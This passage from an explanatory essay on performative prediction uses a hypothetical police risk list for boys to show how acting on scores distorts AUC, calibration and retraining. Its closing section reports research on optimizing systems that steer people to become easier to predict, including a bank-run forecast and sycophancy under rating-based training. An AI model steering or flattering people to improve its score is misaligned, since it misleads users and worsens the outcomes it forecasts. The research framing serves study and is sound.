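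These verdicts hold only if the earlier policy was the same for everyone, a single yes-or-no feature divides people into two groups, and the mix of people stays the same. A police force is most likely to break the first condition, because officers usually know some of the boys already. Suppose there are 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers, and officers used to visit a random half of each group. Visits cut reoffending from 44% to 36% among the high scorers and from 28% to 12% among the low scorers, so 40 high scorers and 20 low scorers reoffended. The force then moves all its visits to the high scorers. As a result, 36 high scorers and 28 low scorers reoffend, four more boys than before. The AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.55, which would be classed as a benefit under the first row of the table.

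The table is also reliable only if the outcome data are accurate, and police records may not be. Suppose 67 of the hundred flagged boys would reoffend without visits and the police would detect 60% of them, which gives the 40 in the example. If visits cut the number of reoffenders to 60 but raise detection to 80%, the police record 48. The AUC then rises to 0.66, which counts as harm in the table, although seven fewer boys reoffended. A change in AUC after launch is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to determine what effect the list had.

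### Why a useful model loses its calibration

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model is useless for deciding whom to treat if it is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it, so calibration is not necessarily a better guide than the AUC.

If the model was calibrated before it was used, a group's score equals its old rate of reoffending. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, the score also equals the new rate, so the rate has not changed. This means that either the group is treated as it was before, or the new treatment has no effect on that rate. A police force therefore cannot expect its list to prevent crime and also expect the scores to stay accurate.

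The proof relies on the yes-or-no feature, which gives each group its own score. In a real model, many different kinds of boy share a score. Suppose a hundred boys score 40%, and half are under 14. Visits raise reoffending among the younger boys from 40% to 48% and lower it among the older ones from 40% to 32%. Together, 24 younger and 16 older boys reoffend, which is still 40 out of a hundred, so the model remains perfectly calibrated even though the visits harm the younger boys and help the older ones.

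For a real list, good calibration before and after launch means only that the *average* effect at each score is about zero, provided that detection and the mix of boys have not changed. Effects on different boys may still cancel out. An assessor can look for such effects by checking calibration separately for younger and older boys, or for boys with and without a record, but will find them only in the groups they think to check.

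The earlier policy matters less here than it did for the AUC. The proof also holds if the force already visited one of the two groups and not the other. It could fail if officers had used their judgement to choose which boys to visit within a group, because a new policy might then swap one set of visited boys for another without changing the group's average.

### Fitting the model again on altered data

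If a list prevents offending, the observed rates drop below the scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains why refitting the model on recent data to correct this produces misleading estimates. The first model estimated boys' risk before officers used scores to decide whom to visit. The second estimates their risk when officers visit the boys whom the first model scores highly. Those estimates no longer apply once the second model replaces the first, because officers stop using the first model's scores to choose whom to visit.

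In the example of the 200 boys, suppose the force visits anyone who scores 35% or more, and the visits cut reoffending among the high scorers from 40% to 32%. The new model scores them at 32%, so the visits stop and reoffending returns to 40%. Liley and colleagues prove that successive scores can keep alternating between two values in this way, though under other conditions they settle.

The same error can make a model underestimate a real danger. In another example from Liley and colleagues, a model learns that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital, and doctors respond by taking patients off it. The next model compares who was on the drug at the start with who later needed emergency care. Most of those patients had stopped taking it by then, so the drug appears safer than it is. Liley and colleagues also show that a fitting method that would be more accurate without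 interventions can perform worse once interventions begin, so an organization might reject an improvement because of its test results.

If acting on a prediction does harm, refitting the model on the results hides that harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient does not get it and dies, as do others like him. After refitting, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. Likewise, if police visits raise reoffending from 40% to 48%, the refitted model will predict 48%, and its calibration will look excellent.

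### Predicting what would happen without a visit

One remedy is to predict the outcome under a stated baseline action, such as no visit. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) calls this a counterfactual model, because for people who were visited, it estimates what would have happened without the visit. The simplest version is trained only on data from people who received the baseline action.

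Testing such a model is harder than fitting it, since nobody can observe how the visited boys would have behaved without visits. Coston and colleagues use doubly robust estimation, which works as follows:

1. Estimate everyone's risk without a visit, and everyone's chance of going without one.
2. For each person who did go without one, take the difference between the actual outcome and the estimated risk.
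3. Divide that difference by the person's chance of going without a visit, and add it to the estimate.

If officers leave alone only one in four boys of a certain kind, the error for each boy left alone counts four times, to make up for the three they visit, whose outcomes without a visit are unknown. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if at least one of the two sets of estimates from the first step is right.

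Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate a family, and the models predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. One model was trained on all the calls, and the other only on those that led to no investigation.

The first model did better under ordinary evaluation, which compares risk scores with what happened. The two models looked equally good when evaluated only on families who had not been investigated. The second model did better under the doubly robust method, because the first had underestimated the risk of families whom an investigation had helped.

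The researchers then checked which model gave high scores to children whom social workers later placed outside the home. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while the counterfactual model had 0.62. If screeners had investigated the half of calls that each model scored highest, they would have missed nearly half of these children using the ordinary model and 27% using the counterfactual model. This check is imperfect because social workers decide on placements and could misjudge the risk, but it does not depend on the doubly robust method.

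Fairness figures can be misleading in the same way. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where a tutor helps boys pass an exam, but girls can't attend because the sessions clash with their sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail *without* a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it marked as likely to fail passed with the tutor's help. Similarly, if police visit one ethnic group more often and the visits reduce risk, a model that accurately predicts risk without visits will appear biased against that group.

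A counterfactual model depends on three assumptions that a police force may find hard to meet. First, the data must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues find this plausible for call screeners, since the data contain most of the information that screeners use. It is much less plausible for the police in Chicago, who chose names partly on intelligence that evaluators never saw. Second, some people of every kind must have gone without the intervention. If a force visits every boy above its threshold, it has no data on how high scorers behave without a visit. Third, a visit to one boy must not affect another boy's behavior, which is doubtful if they offend together.

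### Leaving a random group alone

A hold-out group, made up of randomly chosen people whose scores the force computes but does not act on, avoids the first two problems. Because the group is random, it resembles everyone else and includes high scorers. The force can fit its next model to this group without the bias from its own visits. High scorers whom officers did not visit can't replace the hold-out group, because the officers may have had reasons for not visiting them.

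Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. A larger group means that more people miss out on any benefit of the score, but it also makes the next model more accurate for everyone else. If *N* is the total number of people and *n* the number held out, the total cost is:

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

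Here *k*₁ is the average cost (such as cases of illness) for someone held out, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for someone whose treatment depends on a model fitted to *n* people. Suppose *k*₂(*n*) equals *c* + *a*/*n*, where *c* is the cost with unlimited data and *a* reflects how much a small sample hurts. The total is then lowest when:

*n* = √(*aN* / (*k*₁ − *c*))

The best size for the hold-out group therefore grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a group only twice as large.

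Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a worked example on pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one estimation method gave a best group size of 10,271 (90% range 8,103 to 12,438) and another gave 13,313, about 3% of the total. The expected number of cases was nearly the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164. They advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too big.

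A police force would have to hold out a much larger share. If the constants in the formula were the same for 4,000 young people, the best hold-out size would be about 1,000, or a quarter of them. The real figure would differ because offending is much more common than pre-eclampsia, but small programmes can expect to need more than 3%.

Holding people out looks unfair because some of them miss a benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that everyone eventually gets worse scores without a hold-out group, though they accept that the method is unsuitable where leaving even one person without a score would be intolerable. Their calculation also assumes that acting on a good enough score improves outcomes. This is in doubt for police visits, and if the visits do harm, the boys in the hold-out group are better off.

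### How many people it takes to detect an effect

A force can also use a hold-out group to find out whether its visits change anything, by comparing high scorers in the group with high scorers outside it. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a similar test that an organization can run before it has even built a model. It assigns predictions at random, lets people act on them, and checks whether outcomes differ between the groups. They derive a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

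*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

In this formula, *s* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. For reoffending rates of 40% and 48%, *s* is 0.88 and *d* is 0.08, which gives 296 boys in each group. With groups of that size, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect of eight percentage points about half the time. A standard calculation gives about 600 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. For an increase from 40% to 42%, even Gower-Winter and Krempl's more lenient formula gives more than 4,600 in each group.

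The paper calls effects that are too small to detect with the available numbers "regions of indistinguishability". It suggests that if an organization can't detect a subtle effect, and further testing would be too costly or unethical, deploying the model may be inappropriate unless another method can detect the effect.

Like a calibration check, the test compares averages, so it would miss effects that cancel out. It also depends on accurate outcome data, so a police force would need to interview both groups as well as count their recorded offences.

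Officers can also spoil the comparison by applying what they have learned from the list to boys in the hold-out group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning separate staff to each group, which may be difficult in a small town where every officer knows the same families.

### Monitoring a model in daily use

Few organizations seem to plan for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, does not require developers to report how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.

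An organization that monitors its model may still be unable to tell why the accuracy has changed. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish changes that a model causes from changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. Standard methods for detecting data drift do not separate the two.

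*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test whether a model's predictions affect what happens, by replacing them with a fixed pattern. Cases of one kind all get the same prediction for a set period, then the opposite prediction for the next. If the number of such cases rises and falls with the predictions, the predictions are probably the cause. The method gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs, and the researchers tested it only on artificial data and on real data to which they had added the effect themselves. A police force would struggle to justify giving boys deliberately wrong scores for months, so a hold-out group is more realistic.

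Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend measuring how often staff act on a model's predictions. If a model seems to overestimate risk and doctors consistently treat the patients it flags, the treatment may be working. If doctors ignore the predictions, the model is probably wrong. A police force needs the same information about visits and searches, but its case files may not contain it, as the watchdog found in New South Wales.

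Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster-randomized trial, in which some teams get access to the model and others do not. The trial compares what happens to the people in their care, so it does not need to measure the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Chicago could have run one in 2013 by giving its list to 11 of its 22 police districts, chosen at random. But with so few districts and so few shootings among the listed people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

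## Checking whether retraining settles, and on what

Each new model is trained partly on the effects of the previous one, so a police force could end up retraining forever. Perdomo and colleagues developed the theory of performative prediction largely to find out whether this cycle ends.

Their main device is the distribution map, a rule that pairs every model the force could deploy with the data that would result. If θ stands for the model's parameters (the weights it gives to age, earlier arrests and so on), D(θ) stands for the records the force would have after using that model for a year. The force doesn't know D in advance. It can only deploy a model and see what comes back. Retraining then works like this:

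1. Deploy the current model, θ, and collect the data it produces, D(θ).
2. Find the model with the lowest average error on those data.
3. Deploy that model and start again.

A model is performatively stable if step 2 returns the same model that produced the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this is easy to check by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better than the one in use. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. A harmful model can therefore pass the check.

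### Feedback reduced to two numbers

Hardt analyses a case simple enough to work out by hand:

outcome rate = *s* + *b* × prediction

The baseline risk, *s*, is the part of the rate that does not depend on the prediction. The feedback strength, *b*, is how much the rate changes when the prediction rises by one unit. Suppose officers visit boys in proportion to their scores, and every extra ten points of predicted risk adds five points to the share of boys with a recorded offence. Then *b* is 0.5. Let *s* be 0.20.

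The force fits its first model before any visits, so the model predicts 0.20. Once officers act on that score, the rate becomes 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. If the force measures error by squaring the gap between prediction and outcome, the best prediction for a group of similar boys is the group's observed rate, so the next model predicts 0.30. Acting on that prediction raises the rate to 0.35, and retraining and acting again raises it to 0.375. Each rise is half the one before, and the predictions approach 0.40.

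The final value is the prediction that equals the outcome rate it produces. Solving *p* = *s* + *bp* gives *p* = *s*/(1 − *b*), which is 0.20/0.5 = 0.40.

At a prediction of 0.40, the model is perfectly calibrated and retraining does not change it. But the rate would be 0.20 if nobody acted on the scores, so half the predicted risk comes from people acting on them. The equation describes recorded outcomes, so the extra 0.20 may reflect new offending or better detection.

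| Feedback strength (*b*), with *s* = 20% | First five predictions | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20%, 30%, 35%, 37.5%, 38.8% | 40% |
| 0 | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 20%, 10%, 15%, 12.5%, 13.8% | 13.3% |
| −1 | 20%, 0%, 20%, 0%, 20% | Never settles |
| 1.1 | 20%, 42%, 66%, 93%, over 100% | Never settles |

With a *b* of −0.5 the visits work, and the model settles at about 13%, although the risk without them is still 20%.

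Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final value by *b*, so the predictions settle only if *b* is between −1 and 1. If *b* is 0.5, four rounds remove more than 90% of that distance, but if *b* is 0.9, it takes 22 rounds. For a force that retrains once a year, that is 22 years, and the 15-year-olds on its first list will be 37 by then.

Hardt draws an optimistic conclusion from this model. If *b* is the same for everyone, retraining multiplies every baseline risk by the same factor, so the people with the highest baseline risk still rank highest. Even if 90% of the clicks on a website depended on how the model ranked items and only 10% on their quality, retraining would eventually rank the items by quality.

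The assumption that everyone reacts equally is doubtful for a risk list. Wiley found that arrest was more strongly associated with later delinquency among younger students, so suppose older boys have a baseline risk of 20% and a *b* of 0.1, while younger boys have a baseline risk of 15% and a *b* of 0.5. The older boys' score settles at 22% and the younger boys' at 30%. The model now ranks the younger boys as the greater risk because police attention affects them more. Hardt's equations allow *b* to vary like this, and Hardt notes that the stable predictions may then no longer line up with the baseline.

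### When retraining settles in general

A real model has many parameters, and changing one can affect the data in many ways. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining still settles if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- Sensitivity (ε) is how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance you would have to shift the points in one to turn it into the other.
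- Strong convexity (γ) is how sharply the error curves upward around the best model. If you picture the error as a bowl with the best model at the bottom, a large γ means steep sides, so a small change in the data barely moves the bottom.
- Smoothness (β) limits how much the slope of the bowl can change when a data point or a parameter changes. A smaller β means a smoother error.

By the theorem, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. That shift changes the slope of the bowl by at most εβ, which moves the bottom by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this ratio is below 1, so each retraining changes the model less than the one before.

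In Hardt's example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of *b*, so the condition again requires *b* to lie between −1 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the guarantee needs all three conditions:

- Without strong convexity, even the weakest feedback can keep a model moving forever. In their example, the error is a straight line instead of a bowl, so the best parameter is always at one end of the allowed range. The data then react just enough to make the opposite end best, and the parameter jumps between 1 and −1.
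- Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can greatly change the slope, and retraining may again fail to settle.
- If ε reaches γ/β, the data may move as far as the model does. This happens in the table when *b* is −1.

Many ordinary models do not meet these conditions. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that squared error and the usual error for logistic regression are not strongly convex for every data point, as the theorem requires, unless the developer adds a penalty for large parameters. One boy's record, for example, cannot determine ten parameters. A logistic risk score may still settle, but this theorem does not guarantee it. Hardt's approach does cover logistic models, provided the outcome's log-odds change linearly with the model's output.

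Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, found a sharp boundary where εβ/γ equals 1. As the ratio approaches 1 from below, a stable model still exists, but the number of retraining rounds needed to reach it grows without limit. When the feedback is strong enough to push the ratio above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), a problem that probably has no efficient solution method. It can be this hard even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model.

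That seems to contradict Hardt's one-line formula, which gives a stable prediction for any *b* except 1. But Hardt lets predictions take any value, while Anagnostides and colleagues keep the parameters within limits. With *b* at 1.1 and *s* at 0.20, the formula gives a stable prediction of −200%, which is useless as a risk score.

### Estimating the feedback from two retraining steps

If the simple equation holds, a force does not have to wait for retraining to settle. With a *b* of 0.5, the first three predictions are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. Hardt shows that they are enough to recover both unknowns:

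*b* = (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.5

*s* = 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20

After retraining twice, the force could work out that its predictions will settle at 0.40 and that half of that figure will come from feedback. Hardt suggests using the result to move directly to the stable model. For an assessor, the estimate of *s* is more useful, because it shows what the risk would be if nobody acted on the scores.

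The calculation assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime. Suppose the scores have no effect (*b* is 0), but a local gang war raises the baseline from 20% to 30% and then 35%. The three predictions are again 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, and the formula again gives a *b* of 0.5, so the force would wrongly attribute the increase to its list.

Drift can also hide real feedback. If *b* is 0.5 but the baseline falls from 20% to 15% after the first retraining, the predictions are 20%, 30% and 30%, and the formula gives a *b* of zero. Hardt acknowledges that if *s* or *b* changes over time, the ratio isolates the feedback only with further assumptions about how they change.

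Chance is a problem too, since the formula assumes unlimited data. With 1,000 boys a year, the estimated *b* of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. At the low end the predictions would settle at 31%, and at the high end they would pass 100%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 17,000 boys a year. Waiting for later versions makes the estimate worse, because the changes between versions shrink while the noise stays the same size.

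A hold-out group solves the drift problem because it shows the baseline directly, in the same year and town. If 15% of the boys in it have a recorded offence, compared with 30% of similar boys whom officers visited because of a 30% score, then *b* is (0.30 − 0.15)/0.30 = 0.5. A gang war would raise both rates, so it would not be mistaken for feedback.

### Settled, but neither accurate nor harmless

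A developer can make retraining settle by adding a penalty for large predictions, so that training minimizes the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction. The best prediction is then the observed rate divided by 1 + δ, and retraining settles at *s*/(1 + δ − *b*) if *b* is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

With *b* at 1.1 and no penalty, the predictions in the table ran past 100%. With a penalty of 0.5, they go 20%, 28%, 34%, 38% and so on, and settle at 0.20/(1.5 − 1.1) = 0.50. But when the model predicts 0.50, the outcome rate is 0.20 + 1.1 × 0.50 = 0.75, so the settled prediction is 25 points too low. The prediction itself causes 55 percentage points of the 75% outcome rate.

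A calibration check would detect the error in this model, which predicts a rate of 50% when the actual rate is 75%. But the unpenalized model that settled at 40% would pass the same check, even though its predictions doubled the rate. So once the scores stop changing, an assessor still needs to know whether the developer used a penalty and, either way, needs an estimate of the baseline rate.

Hardt treats the penalty as a useful way to control feedback and shows how to undo its effect on the estimates. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavier penalty can eliminate the meaningful stable points. For a risk list, the greater danger is that a penalty makes the feedback harder to notice without weakening it.

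Fresh data weaken the feedback itself. If half the training records come from a hold-out group, only half the feedback reaches the next model, so a *b* of 1.1 acts like 0.55 and the predictions settle at 44% without a penalty. If all of them do, every version predicts 20%, the risk without visits. Hardt finds a similar pattern in language models trained partly on their own output, where any constant share of real text, however small, eventually pulls the model back towards real text.

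Aiming for calibration does not remove the danger either. Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, predictions that pass a suitable set of calibration tests are performatively stable.

Calibrated predictions may still be the worst available. In Perdomo's example, the outcome rate is one point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but the outcome occurs about half the time, so the average squared error is 0.25. Predicting 0% would produce an outcome rate of 1% and an error of only 0.01. Predicting 100% would produce a rate of 99% and the same error. If the outcome were offending, the first of these two equally accurate forecasts would nearly eliminate it and the second would make it nearly universal.

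### Thresholds

The cases so far assume a gradual response to the score. If the response instead changes abruptly at a threshold, retraining on the latest year's records can make scores alternate forever, as Liley and colleagues describe. In an extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain if the prediction is below one half and impossible otherwise, so retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 without end.

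Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice" in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, because doctors and schools act on thresholds. In their other paper, they say that students' chance of graduating in Wisconsin jumps at the cut-off for extra help. That overstates the Wisconsin evidence, which could not reliably rule out that the flag had no benefit. But their general point holds for any list with a cut-off and an effective treatment.

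Their remedy is to use more than one model. Take again the boys whose rate is 30% without visits and 20% with them, and a threshold of 25%. Suppose the force fits each new version to *all* the years so far, with the same number of boys in each:

| Records so far | Next score | Visits? | Rate that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Yes | 20% |
| 30%, 20% | 25% | Yes | 20% |
| 30%, 20%, 20% | 23.3% | No | 30% |
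| 30%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 25% | Yes | 20% |
| 30%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 20% | 24% | No | 30% |

The score approaches 25%, which is also the average rate over the years. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this for learning methods whose long-run average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a force uses such a method and then picks at random among all the versions it has produced, no single model would have had a lower average error on the resulting data. The proof makes no assumption about how people react.

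This is a strong guarantee about error, but it does not protect the boys. In the table, visits always cut recorded offending by a third, yet the force makes them only about every other year. If it decided based on the effect of visits instead of the scores, it would make them every year.

The number of versions is another obstacle. In their more recent paper, Farina and Perdomo reduce it to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of one over the permitted error. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the permitted error is small. Ignoring constants, a model with 20 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01 would need about 90 versions. That may be feasible for a website that updates its model every few days, but a force that retrains annually would need about 90 years.

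Thresholds cause a different problem if the visits do harm. Suppose two estates have identical boys, 22% of whom have a recorded offence without visits and 30% with them. By chance, the first model scores boys on one estate at 24% and boys on the other at 26%. With a threshold of 25%, only the boys on the second estate get visits. A year later the rates are 22% and 30%, so after retraining only the second estate is still above the threshold. Retraining has settled after one round and the scores are calibrated, but a chance two-point gap in the first scores has become a permanent difference in how police treat identical boys. Only a hold-out group of unvisited boys on the second estate would reveal that the visits are raising its rate.

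A small change in scores has a larger effect when more people score near the threshold. Farina and Perdomo write that the distribution map is discontinuous whenever people act on a threshold, but this is too strong for a population with widely spread scores. Suppose boys who score 25% or higher are put on a list for visits, a visit adds eight percentage points to a boy's chance of a recorded offence, and 40 boys out of 1,000 score between 24% and 25%. Raising every score by one point would put those 40 boys on the list and add about three recorded offences. If all 1,000 boys scored 24.5%, the same change would add 80 recorded offences. A model that uses only a few facts about each person, as Chicago's did, is more likely to give many people the same score. An assessor can check for this by counting the people just above and just below the threshold.

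### Slow reactions and other organizations' models

The basic theory also assumes, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, that the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But a boy who has had a year of police visits may go on reacting to them after the force changes its model, especially if he lost friends or a school place as a result.

Researchers have extended the theory to gradual responses. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier model in which each year's data are a blend of the previous year's data and the data that the current predictive model would eventually produce. Suppose *s* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.5, as before, but only a fifth of the adjustment happens each year. The predictions start at 20%, 22% and 23.8%, and still approach 40%, but they take 22 years to close 90% of the gap instead of four. An evaluator who saw a rise of two points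 a year might easily attribute it to something else.

Here the two-step calculation gives a *b* of (0.238 − 0.22)/(0.22 − 0.20) = 0.9 and an *s* of 0.04. These figures correctly predict the final value of 0.04/0.1 = 40%, but they imply that feedback accounts for nine tenths of it, when the true share is half. A correct forecast of where retraining will settle therefore does not prove that the estimated baseline is right.

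A second organization can also turn a stable loop into an unstable one. Suppose the police and a school each use a model to predict the same boys' offending, and each model has a *b* of 0.6. Either model alone would settle at 0.20/(1 − 0.6) = 50%. Together they have a *b* of 1.2, and the predictions go 20%, 44%, 73% and then past 100%. If the police applied the two-step formula to their own predictions, they would get 1.2 and attribute the school's influence to their own model.

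Farina and Perdomo cite a condition from earlier work by Narang and others under which several models settle together. Each organization has its own ratio εβ/γ, which measures how its data change in response to all the deployed models. The square root of the sum of the squared ratios must be below 1. Three organizations with ratios of 0.5 each meet this condition, with a total of 0.87, but a fourth brings the total to exactly 1, and the guarantee no longer applies. Farina and Perdomo's own guarantee for random mixtures of past versions has no such limit, but it also concerns prediction error, not what happens to the people.

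### How well the theory fits a juvenile risk list

None of these papers is about young people and the police, and some of their assumptions fit a police risk list better than others. The least realistic is perhaps the fixed distribution map, which requires the same model to produce the same data whenever the force uses it. A risk list's effects depend on what officers do with it. Chicago's commanders received almost no instructions about their list, so a single memo could have changed its effects without any change to the model. A change of strategy like the one behind New York's surge in marijuana arrests would outweigh any feedback from a model.

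Hardt's partial answer is that if the feedback stays safely below the limit, the starting point gradually stops affecting the retrained model's predictions, even when the baseline and the feedback keep changing. The effect of an error in the first model therefore fades. But the predictions keep changing along with the baseline and the feedback, so an assessor who waits for them to settle may wait forever.

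The feedback strength, *b*, is also unknown for juvenile risk lists, since no study covered here has measured it. The Californian experiment from the 1970s gives some idea of its possible size. Juveniles whom the police sent to court had a rearrest rate 25 points higher than that of juveniles they released. If a score 50 points higher were enough to move a boy from lenient to harsh treatment, *b* would average 0.5 over that range. If 20 points were enough, it would average 1.25, which is above the limit. The experiment tested responses to an arrest, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that feedback in arrest records could be strong.

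In interviews, however, the two groups reported similar numbers of offences. If those answers are representative, feedback could be strong in a model that predicts arrests but close to zero in actual offending. Retraining on arrests would then raise the scores year after year, even though the boys' behaviour changed little. To check this, a police force would have to estimate *b* separately from its own records and from confidential interviews.

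## Testing whether an optimizing system gains by steering people

Retraining fits each new model to existing records and leaves out the model's effect on future records. A training process that included this effect could lower error in two ways, by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all possible models when each model's error is measured on the outcomes it helps produce.

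Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which can just as well stand for the boys in a town. Suppose half of them have an earlier arrest. If nobody acted on risk scores, 60% of the boys with an arrest and 40% of the others would have a recorded offence in the coming year. The model has a single parameter, θ. It predicts 0.5 + θ for boys with an arrest and 0.5 − θ for the others, and acting on the predictions moves the real rates in the same direction by 0.3θ. For the boys with an arrest, this gives:

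prediction = 0.5 + θ

outcome rate = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3θ

A force that ignores feedback sets θ to 0.10, which matches the original 60%. Retraining settles where θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, which gives 0.143. To find the model with the lowest error, it helps to split the squared error into two parts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij do in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025):

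average squared error = (outcome rate − prediction)² + outcome rate × (1 − outcome rate)

The squared gap measures how wrong the prediction is, and the product measures the uncertainty that remains even if the prediction is right. The product is largest at a rate of 50% and falls to zero as the rate approaches 0 or 100%. In this town the total is 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², which is lowest when θ is 0.25.

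| How the force chooses θ | θ | Prediction | Outcome rate | Squared gap | Remaining uncertainty | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore feedback | 0.10 | 60% | 63% | 0.0009 | 0.2331 | 0.2340 |
| Retrain until stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |
| Minimize error, counting feedback | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.2250 |

The performatively optimal model overstates the risk by 7.5 points and still has the lowest error, because its extreme predictions make the outcomes more lopsided. Among boys without an arrest, the rate falls from 40% to 32.5%. The scores don't change the town's total number of recorded offenders, but they move the two groups' rates further apart, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

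The forecast with the lowest error can also be one that makes a disaster more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and under the formula in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. But if the newspaper judged its AI by squared error, the best forecast would be that a run is certain. That forecast raises the real chance of a run to 94.6%, and its average squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the correct forecast of 10%.

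### When training finds this strategy

Ordinary retraining does not produce this strategy, and even undoes it. If the force starts with θ at 0.25 and repeatedly refits the model to the resulting records, θ falls to 0.175, then 0.153, approaching 0.143. The system gains by steering only if the effects of deployment influence which model the developer ends up with.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a model could come to steer people through its predictions. The model may search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets may keep whichever models do best in use. A model trained only on historical data may generalize unexpectedly once its predictions can affect the outcome. Developers may also build powerful models without the usual process of making many small adjustments that each reduce the error.

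For a police force, the most likely of these is selection. Suppose three similar towns each try one of the models in the table, and the regional force then buys the one with the lowest error. The force will tend to buy the model that steers, even though nobody designed that model to steer. With 1,000 boys in each town, chance could easily hide such small differences, but the steering model would still have a lower error than the stable one about 70% of the time. A website that compares thousands of versions on millions of users can select for steering much more reliably.

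Finding the exact optimum is harder than finding a stable model because the developer must know how every other model would have performed if deployed, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains. Selection can still do harm without reaching the optimum if it favours models closer to it.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards that depend on the results of its actions, so its influence on the world is part of the training signal by design. Language model developers often use a version in which people rate answers and training favors the highly rated ones. An answer can get a high rating because it is right or because it flatters the rater. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such training creates pressure toward answers that steer people. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to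 tell users what they want to hear, as a current example of misaligned behavior.

### Early tests of hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which training methods lead a system to act on an incentive to steer. They call the incentive hidden if steering would improve the system's score but training does not lead the system to steer.

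In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Doing this increases the model's error now but reduces it later.

In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Frequent cooperation means that the delayed benefit has influenced training.

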